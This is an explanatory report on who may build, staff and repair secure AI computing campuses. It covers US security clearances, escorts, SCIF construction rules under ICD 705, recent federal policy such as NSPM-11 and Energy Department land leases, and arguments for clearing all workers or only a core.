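# Cleared workers, escorts and contractor maintenance at large secure computing sites

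## Who works at a secure data center, and what clearances and escorts are

A secure data center is a computing site that holds classified government information, or AI models that their owner guards to a similar standard. Firewalls and encryption defend the site against network attacks but do much less against a person standing in front of an open server. Many people need physical access to keep a data center running, including electricians, pipefitters, technicians who replace failed parts, cleaners and guards. Personnel security is the part of site security that determines which of them may enter, where they may go, and who watches them.

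US agencies have long controlled access to secure sites in two ways. They grant some workers a security clearance, a government finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Most other workers who have to come inside get an escort, an authorized person who stays with them and watches them. These practices developed for laboratories, embassies and office suites. AI companies are now planning campuses that draw a gigawatt of electricity, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The most valuable thing to steal from these companies is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, told Axios that foreign intelligence services were targeting the AI labs'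 models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

People disagree about how to staff a campus like that. Some would clear every worker. Others would clear a core of permanent staff and escort everyone else. A third group would let AI companies vet their own workers and would rely on hardware that keeps the weights unreadable even to someone with physical possession of the machine. Much of the dispute depends on practical facts: how many people a campus needs, whether the clearance system could process that many, whether vetting catches dangerous insiders, and how partly cleared workforces have fared at other sites.

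### From bare ground to refit

Most of a campus is not secret. The protected area, where a person can reach classified information or guarded models, is what matters. A new site has no protected area at first. It develops as the work proceeds, and the risk from any one worker changes as the area develops.

Construction starts with the trades that any large warehouse needs: surveyors, equipment operators, concrete crews, ironworkers and roofers. At this point, the only things on the site worth copying are the drawings, which show where the cables and guard posts will go. A hostile worker could also hide a microphone or transmitter inside a wall or floor slab, where it may stay for the life of the building. Finding it later can mean tearing out finished work. A worker can also leave a weak spot, such as a partition that stops short of the true ceiling, for someone else to use years afterwards.

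Electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers and controls technicians come next. Apart from its computers, most of an AI campus is equipment for power and cooling, so this stage takes a long time and many workers. It also brings the first vendor technicians, who work for an equipment supplier or service firm and install or repair machines on site. These technicians come from the makers of transformers, switchgear, generators, batteries and chillers, and some set up a remote-support connection before they leave. The main danger is sabotage. A wrong setting on a protective relay, or altered software in a pump controller, can go unnoticed until an attacker wants to stop the cooling. Wiring also creates a spying risk, because power and ground lines can carry faint signals out of a room.

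Riggers, fiber installers and technicians from the server and network vendors then arrive with the machines. From this point, a hostile worker can alter hardware by swapping a circuit board, adding a component or loading modified firmware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), singles out two low-level targets among the threats it lists. These are the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators run a server remotely even when the server is switched off, and the UEFI, the firmware that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Somebody who controls either one operates at a lower level than the software that would normally look for intruders, and a technician who is alone with a rack for ten minutes may be able to reach both.

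The testing phase is easy to overlook. For weeks or months, independent commissioning engineers, factory representatives, controls programmers and crews with load banks (large heaters that imitate the power draw of computers) work on systems that are nearly live. Many of them have administrator passwords. Temporary accounts and network links are normal during testing, and an account that nobody deletes afterwards can be used to get back in later. Failures are also normal, which makes sabotage harder to spot. A coupling that bursts in the second week, for example, looks like an ordinary startup fault.

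Once the site is operating, fewer people work there, but the stakes are higher because the weights are on the premises and can be copied for the first time. Data center technicians, facility engineers, network staff, guards and cleaners come every day, while delivery drivers and fire-alarm inspectors come occasionally. Regular staff also learn the site's routines and weaknesses, such as which cameras are broken and which colleagues don't check badges.

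Repair brings outsiders back to the most sensitive spot on the site. In a very large fleet of machines, some part is always failing. The person who fixes it opens a server that was recently running a guarded model, often connects a diagnostic laptop, and carries the old part away. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a storage drive keeps its data. Even if a technician has labeled the drive dead, whoever receives it may be able to read it unless the operator encrypted it or destroys it on site. The replacement part is also a risk, because it comes from a supply chain that the site does not control.

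A refit combines all of this. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and a new generation usually needs heavier power feeds and different cooling, so the construction trades return while the neighboring halls are still running. This can put a construction-sized workforce on the other side of a wall from model weights in use. A refit is arguably the worst stage in a site's life for a security manager, and plans will miss it if they assume construction happens only once, before any secrets are on site.

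Clearances address the theft of model weights more directly than sabotage. To copy weights, a person has to reach the machines or the network behind them, so restricting who may enter the protected area helps prevent theft. But a person can wreck a chiller without knowing any secrets or going near a server. Whether a clearance rule helps prevent sabotage depends on what the operator includes in the protected area. If the pump yard and electrical rooms are outside it, the people who work there face only whatever checks their employer runs.

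### Levels of clearance

The US government sorts classified information by how much harm its disclosure could do. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, sets out the standard levels. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, calls a clearance an "access authorization" and has its own two grades, L and Q.

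| Term | What it opens | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information whose disclosure could damage national security | The lowest level |
| Secret | Information whose disclosure could do serious damage | The usual middle level |
| Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage | The highest level, with a deeper investigation |
| Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Particular intelligence inside named control systems and compartments | An addition for holders of Top Secret, not a higher level |
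| L | Secret national security information, but nuclear weapons data only up to Confidential | Roughly Secret |
| Q | Nuclear weapons data and other classified information up to Top Secret | Roughly Top Secret |

L and Q clearances exist because nuclear secrets have a separate legal basis, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers what it calls Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Subpart 952.2—Text of Provisions and Clauses* defines this in its contract terms as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to make energy. An AI campus would not normally hold any Restricted Data, but the clearances are relevant because the Energy Department is leasing out land for AI campuses and its laboratories are among the likely customers.

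A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read any information or enter any room. Walsh and colleagues give three conditions for access: the government has found the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a confirmed need to know the specific information. An electrician with a Top Secret clearance should not enter a hall where they have no work to do. This matters on a large campus, because knowing that everyone there is eligible for access doesn't settle who should be in which room.

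Applicants for a clearance need a sponsor, either a government agency or an approved contractor, to request it for work that requires one. The sponsor makes a conditional job offer. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and usually gives fingerprints, and the agency runs first checks on credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records. Some agencies then issue an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time. An investigator reviews the records and, if the clearance level requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 percent of these investigations. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then weighs the file against government-wide guidelines. Some agencies add a polygraph or a medical exam. Each agency judges risk for its own mission, so one may accept a history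 that another rejects. Those who pass undergo continuous vetting, with automated checks of records for as long as they hold the clearance.

Sponsorship is probably the most awkward part of the clearance process for a builder. An electrical subcontractor cannot get two hundred workers cleared in the hope of winning a secure job later, because clearances require an existing need. The length of the wait that follows is a separate problem.

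According to Walsh and colleagues, federal agencies also do a lesser form of vetting, judging whether people are fit for "public trust" positions. These positions carry no access to classified information, but misconduct in them could still harm government operations. At an AI campus, the model weights are usually a company's commercial property and not classified, so a clearance, which is a finding about classified information, is a slightly odd tool for guarding them. Public trust vetting does not solve this problem, because it covers only people who work for the government or on its behalf. It does show that the government can vet people for sensitive work without first classifying the work.

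### Citizens, US persons and companies

A 1995 executive order restricts clearances to US citizens, with narrow exceptions under which noncitizens with rare and necessary skills may get limited access. "US person" is a wider term that, in export-control law, covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain refugees and people with asylum. A green-card holder can therefore meet a requirement that only US persons work on a building, but normally can't meet a requirement for cleared workers, even if a background investigation would find no problems.

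A facility clearance, despite its name, is a finding about a company. The Energy Department requires one, along with information about foreign ownership, control or influence, whenever it expects a contract or subcontract to need employees with access authorizations. The company fills in a standard form on its foreign interests and must report changes. The department can end the contract if it finds a foreign influence that the company cannot or will not remove. Federal law also bars agencies from awarding a company controlled by a foreign government any national security contract that requires access to the most closely held categories of information, unless the Secretary grants a waiver.

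Under the Department of Energy clause, a prime contractor must write much the same terms into every subcontract whose workers will need access authorizations. Before the government starts its own checks, the contractor must verify the applicant's education, contact personal references and employers from the past three years, check with local police where the law allows, run a credit check, and test for illegal drugs. The contractor normally may not put the applicant in the post until the authorization is granted. If the local security office agrees to an earlier start, the new hire may not see anything classified until then.

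Even at nuclear sites, the company screens workers first and the government investigates them afterwards. Those who would leave vetting to AI companies are proposing to keep the company screening and drop the government investigation.

### Rooms, accreditation and escorts

A cleared person from a cleared company still needs an approved place to work. For the most tightly held intelligence, that place is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which is a room, a floor or a whole building that the government has accredited for sensitive compartmented information. The intelligence directive ICD 705, with its standards and technical specifications, governs how agencies build and run SCIFs, including the walls, the doors and the nationality of the builders. An accrediting official approves the security plan before work begins and certifies the finished facility. The official can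 therefore refuse to accredit a finished building if the contractor didn't use the kind of workers specified in the plan.

Some government data halls are SCIFs. A commercial hall full of AI chips is not one, and would become one only if an agency wanted to process compartmented intelligence there and an accrediting official agreed.

Unescorted access is permission to enter a protected area without an escort. It usually requires the right clearance, a need to be there, and the site's approval, which in practice is a badge that opens the door. People without this access can enter only with an escort. Before an uncleared visitor enters, staff cover or switch off anything the visitor should not see. The escort then keeps the visitor in view throughout the visit.

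How much protection this gives depends on how well the escort knows the equipment. A guard can see that a technician has taken a board out of a cabinet, but only someone who knows the equipment nearly as well as the technician can tell whether the board going back in is the right one, or whether the command the technician has just typed belongs to the repair. People with that knowledge are scarce and have other work. It is also much harder to watch three hundred people pulling cable through an unfinished hall than one technician at a rack. For building work, agencies therefore also use construction surveillance technicians, cleared observers trained to look for hidden devices and tampering. They monitor the work itself rather than individual workers, including anything that will be enclosed behind drywall.

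### What US policy asks of AI campuses

The US government has said more about wanting secure AI facilities than about who should work in them. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use that could resist the most capable state attackers, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan also called for new technical standards for these sites.

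On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a more specific order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing resources across the national security agencies. The roadmap "should include the commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities" with high security requirements, to the extent Congress funds them. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" private companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, the physical and cyber security of data centers, and help with personnel vetting.

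The wording is vague about staffing. The roadmap concerns computing for the government's own use. The partnerships are for willing companies and may include, among other things, help with vetting. Those passages don't require a company to clear anyone, and they don't specify whether "assisting with personnel vetting" means sponsoring clearances, checking names against intelligence databases, or giving advice. The database checks might well be the most useful help the government could offer, since no company can run them itself.

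The deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026. No roadmap had appeared publicly by early December, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because documents on secure facilities are often not made public and the same memorandum provides for a classified annex. On 8 December the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026), a Reuters story, suggests that the more immediate motive for the announcement was press reports that the agency was holding back the companies' research on cryptography. In the remarks that Reuters and Axios carried, the agency did not connect the work to the June memorandum or mention vetting. The work may be the partnership that the President ordered, or something older under a new description.

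Technical standards are not much further along. NIST opened a draft guideline by Guo and Tomlinson (SP 800-239) for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. It covers only the computing environment: how users get in, how administrators manage the machines, and how the machines compute and store data. Guo and Tomlinson say a complete standard would also need to cover the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain, and the personnel, but they leave these to a "correlative initiative". These areas include nearly everything that the trades in the earlier stages touch. NIST did put facility construction and physical and personnel security on the agenda of its *Securing AI Data Center* workshop that month. Even a finished guideline would not bind private companies, since use outside the government is voluntary.

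The Energy Department has more leverage because it owns land. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered developers about 245 acres in two areas at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One area is just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, outside its fence. The other includes the site of the K-25 plant, which enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. A history museum next to the K-25 site has visitors every day. The department reports no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions for either area.

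That line describes existing conditions at Oak Ridge, on land that is mostly empty. The terms for a future tenant are stricter. Development and construction "will be subject to DOE security requirements", which the request leaves to the government to decide. The tenant must put up a fence or boundary marking where the government thinks one necessary, and may not build or do anything that harms the site's security. Only companies organized in the United States, with majority domestic ownership and control, may bid. The department reviews every bid for foreign influence and keeps monitoring for it throughout the lease. It can bar a particular person or firm from taking part, and the bidder cannot appeal.

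These terms screen for foreign ties, but not for whether the person installing the switchgear is in debt, has a criminal record or can keep a secret, all of which a clearance investigation examines. The department wanted capacity "to meet commercial market needs", and also hoped that one of the areas might serve the laboratory's own computing from late 2028. If the laboratory put classified work there, the contract would presumably include the access-authorization clause, and the campus would then have both cleared and uncleared workers.

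The department has also offered land at other sites. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt AI data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, with about two gigawatts of generation beside it. NNSA (2026) says the selection is not a final award and is subject to safety and security evaluations. The lease could still include staffing terms.

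In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the annual defense policy law, Congress directs the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI systems, including insider threats within its own workforce. Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI*, a law-firm commentary, that the framework covers AI that the Pentagon acquires and will put requirements on contractors. The framework may therefore impose personnel rules, but only on companies that sell to the military.

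The closest thing to a clearance mandate for private AI work would cover cryptography researchers, not electricians or server technicians. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), another Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who describe draft NSA rules requiring a US clearance for anyone in the AI industry doing sensitive cryptography research. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The proposal still helps show how a mandate could affect a workforce. Foreign experts at AI companies would need exemptions or have to leave the work, and one of the sources said some cryptographers could lose the right to read their own results. According to the same people, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, without a rule requiring it.

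As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require a commercial AI campus to use cleared staff. Such requirements come from contracts, when a company takes on classified work, sells AI to the Pentagon or leases federal land, and they extend only to what the contract covers. A company that keeps its own models on its own land can hire whom it likes, within ordinary employment and export law. It also has no government sponsor, so if it wanted every pipefitter on the site to hold a Secret clearance, it would first have to find an agency willing to request the clearances.

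## The case for using cleared workers throughout

The strictest view on staffing is that everyone who builds or repairs a secure AI campus should hold a clearance. Its supporters start from the risk that a builder hides a transmitter in a wall or slab, where a search team may never find it. If an operator learns in year three that someone on the concrete crew worked for a foreign intelligence service, canceling that person's badge won't remove a device hidden in the structure. They conclude that workers must be cleared before construction starts. The standard example is the US embassy in Moscow, where Soviet builders hid listening devices in the structure.

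A device that lasts as long as the building doesn't have to work fast. At one megabit per second, slower than most home connections, it could send a terabyte of model weights off the site in about three months. But it would have to reach a machine or cable that carries the weights unencrypted, and a microphone in a data hall would mostly pick up fan noise. So the argument for cleared workers is strong for cable routes, control rooms, the controls for power and cooling, and the rooms where staff type passwords or keep encryption keys, but much weaker for the outer shell of a warehouse.

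A single clearance rule for all workers is also simpler to apply, because nobody has to decide on which day an unfinished hall becomes a protected area, or whether the pump yard is part of it. A refit beside running machines needs no separate workforce policy either.

The best-known similar argument in the AI debate is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought and would lose their model weights and research secrets to China. His proposals included data centers with no connection to outside networks, cleared personnel, and physical security equal to that of the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs and undergo far stricter vetting. He expected the US government to take a leading role in AI development within a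 few years. His proposals dealt mainly with how sites and research offices are run, and much less with who builds them.

The best support for using cleared workers throughout comes from the older rules that US intelligence agencies follow when they build their own secure rooms. Few people, if any, seem to have argued publicly in 2025 or 2026 for clearing every electrician on a commercial AI campus, and NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, does not call for it.

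### Before anyone breaks ground

*ICD 705 SCIFs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires agencies to keep all sensitive compartmented information in accredited facilities, known as SCIFs. Two other documents explain how to build a SCIF. They are ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICS 705-1, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021, version 1.5.1), which specifies details as small as the spacing of the wall studs.

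A SCIF project needs a sponsor, separate from the sponsors of any individual clearances. Under ICS 705-1, planning starts only when an accrediting official takes the project on. Under the 2021 specifications, agencies are then to settle the security plans with that official before anyone designs the construction plans, orders materials or awards contracts.

The main product of this stage is the construction security plan. The site security manager, who is responsible for all security on the project, writes it, and the accrediting official must approve it before the agency awards the construction contract. Bidders can then price any citizenship or clearance rules the plan sets for workers. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a briefing by three designers at the engineering firm AECOM, lists the plan's contents: dates and locations, the risk assessment, the neighboring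 spaces, control of documents, the buying, shipping and storage of materials, the construction workers, and site security.

The site security manager inspects the work periodically and must report any violation or departure from the plan to the accrediting official within three business days. The accrediting official decides whether the project is big enough to need a full-time manager. On a small job, someone already on site can take on the role as an extra duty. Abroad, the manager also keeps a list of every worker, which goes into the building's permanent accreditation file. If a worker leaves the job under unusual circumstances, the manager must write a report so that the accrediting official can look for signs of espionage.

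Drawings need protection from the start. If plans are identified as showing a SCIF, ODNI's standard forbids anyone to send or post them on unprotected computer systems or the internet without encryption. Some plans are also classified. On a commercial campus, dozens of subcontractors would normally share drawings through an ordinary project website. Brown and colleagues warn that the document rules also apply to small subcontractors and create extra costs and difficulties for them.

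### Watching people and materials

Some control over who enters the construction site is mandatory everywhere. Inside the United States, the details largely depend on the plan. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests considering identity checks, random searches at the gates, signs listing banned items, barriers and vehicle inspections.

Abroad, the rules add two kinds of specialist. One kind, construction surveillance technicians, watches uncleared workers. These technicians hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in surveillance and the building trades, so they can recognize work that has no legitimate purpose. In countries with a low or medium technical threat (the US government's rating of how likely local spies are to plant devices), they start when SCIF construction or the installation of major utilities begins, whichever comes first. In high-threat and critical-threat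 countries, they start earlier if the builders first put up public or administrative areas next to the SCIF. Someone must watch the utility lines where they enter the perimeter and whenever a crew fills in a trench. The security plan sets the number of technicians according to the size of the project, not by a fixed ratio of technicians to workers.

Cleared American guards control the gates. They screen uncleared workers, vehicles and equipment on the way in and out, keep out weapons and electronic devices, and make random inspections of the site. They need a Secret clearance, or Top Secret at embassies and other posts under an ambassador's authority. Local guards may do some of the searching under the American guards' supervision, but may not move around the site without an escort. At the end of the work, the surveillance technicians check and secure the area, then hand it over to the American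 guards.

The overseas rules for materials are stricter than many of those for people. Cleared US citizens may choose some building materials at random from general construction stock, up to 35 percent in low-threat and medium-threat countries and 25 percent in the others. They may exceed those shares only if they can inspect each item. Random selection presumably helps because a hostile service can't tell which sheets of drywall will end up in the SCIF, so it would have to tamper with a great many of them. Items the site can't inspect must come from a trusted source, either under a courier's constant control or in a container that would reveal tampering. If the escort loses sight of such a shipment, the builders may not use it. Buyers should also avoid returning to the same local shop, because a foreign service could notice the pattern.

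These purchasing rules apply only outside the United States, but they show a gap in the case for cleared workers. A cleared electrician can unknowingly install a compromised circuit breaker. An AI campus contains far more bought equipment than an office does, much of it from long international supply chains, so clearing the installers would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

### Where the rules demand a clearance

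The rules separate general construction from finishing work. Finishing covers closing up the walls, hanging and sealing wallboard, fitting trim and floorboards, and painting. After that, nobody can see into the wall cavity without damaging the wall. The table gives the requirements in the 2021 specifications for domestic SCIFs and for overseas SCIFs outside an ambassador's authority. Embassies also follow State Department standards, and where the two conflict, the stricter one applies.

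| Work | Citizenship | Clearance | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SCIF in the United States, general and finishing work | US citizens preferred, other US persons allowed | None | Whatever the security plan contains |
| New SCIF abroad, general work | US citizens and US firms, with exceptions on military sites | None | Construction surveillance technicians, unless the crew holds Top Secret |
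| Finishing work abroad, low or medium threat | US citizens | Secret | As the security plan requires |
| Finishing work abroad, high or critical threat | US citizens | Top Secret | As the security plan requires |
| Renovating an existing SCIF abroad | US citizens | Top Secret, or Secret with a Top Secret escort | Technicians or cleared escorts watch any uncleared demolition crew |

For a new SCIF inside the United States, the rules do not require any builder to hold a clearance, even for closing up the walls. They require a US company and workers who are at least US persons, a category that includes green-card holders. If the workforce includes noncitizens, the accrediting official must ensure that the plan includes measures to offset the risk. Under ODNI's standard, renovation workers who have to enter a SCIF that is already operating need a clearance or a cleared escort, though the requirement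 can be relaxed if there is a solid temporary barrier.

The two documents differ slightly on surveillance technicians. ICS 705-1 requires them only outside the United States and only when the contractors are not cleared. The 2021 specifications describe their duties in the chapter that covers all permanent SCIFs. There, the technicians monitor the work "when required by the AO" (the accrediting official). An official could read that as permission to use them inside the United States, but is not obliged to.

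Uncleared workers abroad still have to give their personal details and, where local law allows, their fingerprints before the project starts. If the accrediting official admits foreign nationals, the site security manager must check criminal and security files in the United States and the host country, as well as CIA records. Workers from countries on the government's critical-threat list may not take part.

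The overseas rules reflect some of the concern behind the first-wall argument. When an agency expands a SCIF into space that it has not controlled at the Secret level, it must tear out as much of the existing interior as possible and rebuild. In the most threatened buildings, a technical team must also search the finished SCIF for hidden devices. The drafters evidently did not think a search alone could make a wall built by strangers trustworthy.

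### Revisions since 2021

Recent accounts of these rules contradict each other. *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law-firm note by Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), describes a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705, the largest in 15 years, with stricter requirements for shielding against stray radio signals. Later sources do not support this. Instead, ODNI issued a memorandum dated 15 January 2025. According to Brown and colleagues, it stopped agencies from reaccrediting old SCIFs under earlier standards, required them to identify the necessary upgrades by the end of 2025, and set the end of 2028 as the deadline for finishing them. That would force many owners to rebuild, and may be what the lawyers were referring to.

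On 4 May 2026 the government withdrew the requirement for formal upgrade plans. According to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an analysis by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, version 1.5.1 remains in force, a revision is coming, and contractors no longer have a single government-wide deadline. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), a July article by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, still gives the old deadline of the end of 2028.

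The revision of ICS 705-1 could change who may build a SCIF. At the March public meeting of NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of federal agencies and cleared contractors, an audience member asked whether the government still wanted to limit SCIF construction to US citizens. ODNI's representative was not aware of the idea and offered to look into it. LaToya Coleman, an industry member, recalled an official telling the committee a year earlier that the restriction was under consideration, but she did not know whether it had reached the current draft. According to NISPPAC's minutes, members expected the new version in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Cushman & Wakefield still described it as forthcoming.

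Such a change would move the rules only slightly toward the stricter view. It would exclude green-card holders and refugees, but any citizen could still enter without a background investigation.

### The objection from the government's own practice

Opponents can reply that US intelligence agencies do not require cleared drywallers for domestic rooms that hold their most closely guarded secrets, so it is odd to require them for a commercial data center. Even in the most hostile countries, uncleared Americans may do the general construction if trained observers watch them. The agencies do not require observers when the crew holds Top Secret clearances, so for this stage of the work they treat watching people and clearing them as substitutes.

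Supporters are only partly right if they answer that the rules set a minimum. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows extra protection where the risk is significant, but exceeding a standard takes a formal waiver, even when the reason is risk. Under ICS 705-1, the request has to document the risk and goes to the head of the intelligence agency or a delegate. An accrediting official who wanted a fully cleared crew for a SCIF in Ohio might therefore need permission to require one. The agencies want SCIFs that they can all share on the same terms, and they have some interest in keeping costs down.

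A better answer is that the overseas rules are stricter than the domestic ones because the drafters judged the threat to be greater abroad. A site holding the weights of a leading AI model could attract the same foreign intelligence services wherever it is, and they would know about it years in advance, because a gigawatt campus needs public permits and a grid connection. On this reasoning, an AI campus in Texas should follow the rules for a high-threat foreign capital.

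Location still matters a good deal, however. In a hostile capital, the host government can influence the labor pool, the suppliers, the buildings next door and the police. In Texas, a foreign intelligence service has to recruit or place an individual worker without the FBI noticing. And if an AI campus did adopt the overseas rules in full, they would require surveillance technicians during general construction and cleared crews only for finishing. Using cleared workers throughout would go beyond what these rules require for a new building even in the most dangerous countries.

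Supporters also argue that clearances work better than surveillance at large sites. When many crews are pulling cable in several buildings at once, the number of surveillance technicians has to grow with the site, or much of the work goes unwatched. A clearance covers each worker wherever they are. This seems to be the strongest argument for using cleared workers, although it assumes that an investigation would have identified the dangerous worker.

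A site could address much of the concern more cheaply by borrowing from the overseas rules, which require clearance for work that is about to be hidden. On an AI campus, cleared crews would close up walls, seal cable routes and commission control systems, while uncleared crews would do the earthworks and steelwork under observation.

### Oak Ridge's classified computing hall

The Government Computing Facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is a useful test because it applies SCIF rules to a building that resembles an AI data center. The project's fact sheet, *Government Computing Facility*, describes a classified building of about 329,000 gross square feet in Melton Valley, with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. Two data halls sit on the upper floor of a two-story block, above the mechanical and electrical equipment. A three-story wing beside them will house operators,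 researchers and support staff. The laboratory says design and construction will "adhere strictly" to ICD 705.

The project is at an early stage. In January 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory advertised for someone to lead cost and schedule control on "phase 1" (*Senior Project Controls Staff Member*, 2026). In May, it invited prospective bidders to an online overview. The fact sheet gives no cost, completion date or labor rules.

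The default rules for a domestic SCIF would let US persons without clearances build the whole facility. The laboratory or its accrediting official may have asked for more. The construction security plan would show whether they did, but agencies don't publish such plans, so the facility can't yet serve as a precedent for either side. If the plan does require cleared tradespeople throughout construction, that would be the best evidence so far that the government considers them necessary for large computing halls.

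According to slides from the Society of American Military Engineers, classified equipment may move into a building only after the space has at least an interim accreditation, and technicians set up the classified networks after that. Until then, the only secrets in the building are those in its design. The owner can therefore use ordinary tradespeople first and cleared staff afterwards, provided the owner trusts the inspections in between.

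The facility is large for a SCIF but small for an AI campus. A one-gigawatt campus would need as much power as 10 to 14 such buildings, at 70 to 100 megawatts each. At the same ratio of floor space to power, it would have roughly 3.3 to 4.7 million square feet. The true figure would probably be lower, since AI halls pack more power into each square foot and would not each need a three-story office wing. Even so, a security plan for a gigawatt campus would have to cover a site about ten times the size of what may already be an unusually large SCIF project.

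### What construction security adds to cost and time

Published figures give the cost of secure buildings as a whole, not the separate costs of guards, surveillance technicians and cleared labor. Fisher puts the cost of an ICD 705 area at "several times" that of ordinary office space. Most of that difference may come from the building itself, including shielding, soundproofing, special doors and alarms. The multiple would not apply to a data center, where the chips, power and cooling cost far more than the building itself.

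Cleared contractors also complain about the cost. Christopher Stolkey, an industry member of NISPPAC, told its March meeting that security chiefs with an extra million dollars would spend it first on insider threats, cyber defenses and the supply chain, not on the additional shielding against stray signals that the government was asking for. He was making a contractor's argument for lighter building rules, but his comment also suggests that people who run secure sites worry more about whom they let in than about how the building is constructed.

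Estimates of time are a little firmer. Stolkey said accrediting a facility can take 12 to 18 months, and Stolley and colleagues call that range typical. Cushman & Wakefield allow 12 to 24 months "or longer" for planning, construction and accreditation together. The estimates are consistent only if the stages overlap or many projects take longer than 24 months. All three come from people who deal mainly with contractors' offices and laboratories, so they are a rough guide at best to a gigawatt campus.

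A delay of that length would be expensive for an AI company, whose chips lose much of their value within a few years. The owner could reduce the loss by seeking accreditation one hall at a time. Interim accreditation also helps, since an official can grant it after a successful inspection, before all the paperwork is complete.

Requiring everyone to be cleared would add a different delay. Under the present domestic rules, an owner can start building with uncleared crews while investigators vet the people who will later run the site. If the builders also needed clearances, construction could not start until their investigations were finished.

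## The case for a cleared core with everyone else under escort

An owner can avoid most of that delay by clearing only the people who regularly enter the protected area alone. Specialists who go in occasionally need no clearance if somebody competent watches them throughout. People who work elsewhere on the campus face only their employer's checks. Supporters of this approach accept that uncleared crews will build most of the site, and focus on who can reach the secrets afterwards.

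Agencies already run finished facilities in much this way. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog of safeguards, includes a control on unescorted access, PE-2(3). The organization that runs a system chooses what people must have to enter alone: clearances for all the information on the system, formal access approvals, a need for that information, or an authorization the organization defines itself. Anyone who doesn't meet the requirement needs an escort who is authorized to be there. A company without a government sponsor could use the last option to build a core of people it has vetted itself, though they would not be cleared.

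Escorting makes the most sense for rare visitors. A technician who services one model of switchgear might spend two days a year at a campus, but a background investigation takes as much work for that person as for a permanent employee. Some specialists are also foreign citizens who work for a manufacturer abroad and normally can't get a US clearance. If everyone must be cleared, the owner has to find someone else to fix the machine.

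### Where the boundary could run

The size of the protected area determines how many people need a clearance or an escort. When a SCIF fills an entire building, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires access control at the building's perimeter. If a whole data center building is one SCIF, the owner would therefore have to clear or escort the person who fixes the office lights. Accrediting each hall separately requires more secure walls and doors, but far fewer people have to pass through them.

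*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test for where the cleared core should end. The draft describes how to protect AI systems at Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a RAND scale and one meant to withstand the most capable states. It defines a Red Zone as an area where protected information may be stored or processed, and a Black Zone as an area with no network path to that information.

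By this test, the power yard can stay outside the protected area. Its transformers, generators and switchgear hold no weights, and the owner can keep their controls off any network that reaches the machines running the models. Sabotage is still possible, but the owner can limit it without clearing electricians. NIST recommends protecting power equipment from damage and offers an optional control for running backup cables well apart from the main ones. The owner could also bar any one contractor from working on both a feed and its backup.

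It is harder to decide whether the cooling plant belongs inside the protected area. Chillers, towers and main pumps can stay outside, but liquid cooling needs pipes, valves and small pumping units at the racks, so whoever services those must work inside. The plant's control system may also have links both inside and outside the area. For a SCIF, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a record of whether building control systems are inside and of every external connection to them, but it doesn't require the plant to be inside. A sensible compromise would be to leave the plant outside, lock its control room and require two authorized people to approve each change in settings.

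Most of the building shell can also stay outside, including offices, outer corridors and the roof over them, except for any surface that bounds a data hall. A plumber drilling through the wall of a running hall needs watching, even when standing in a public corridor. Communications cables should enter a SCIF through a single opening where possible, and staff must account for each cable. Loading docks also need care because hardware passes through them, and NIST suggests that sites may have to isolate delivery areas from the computers.

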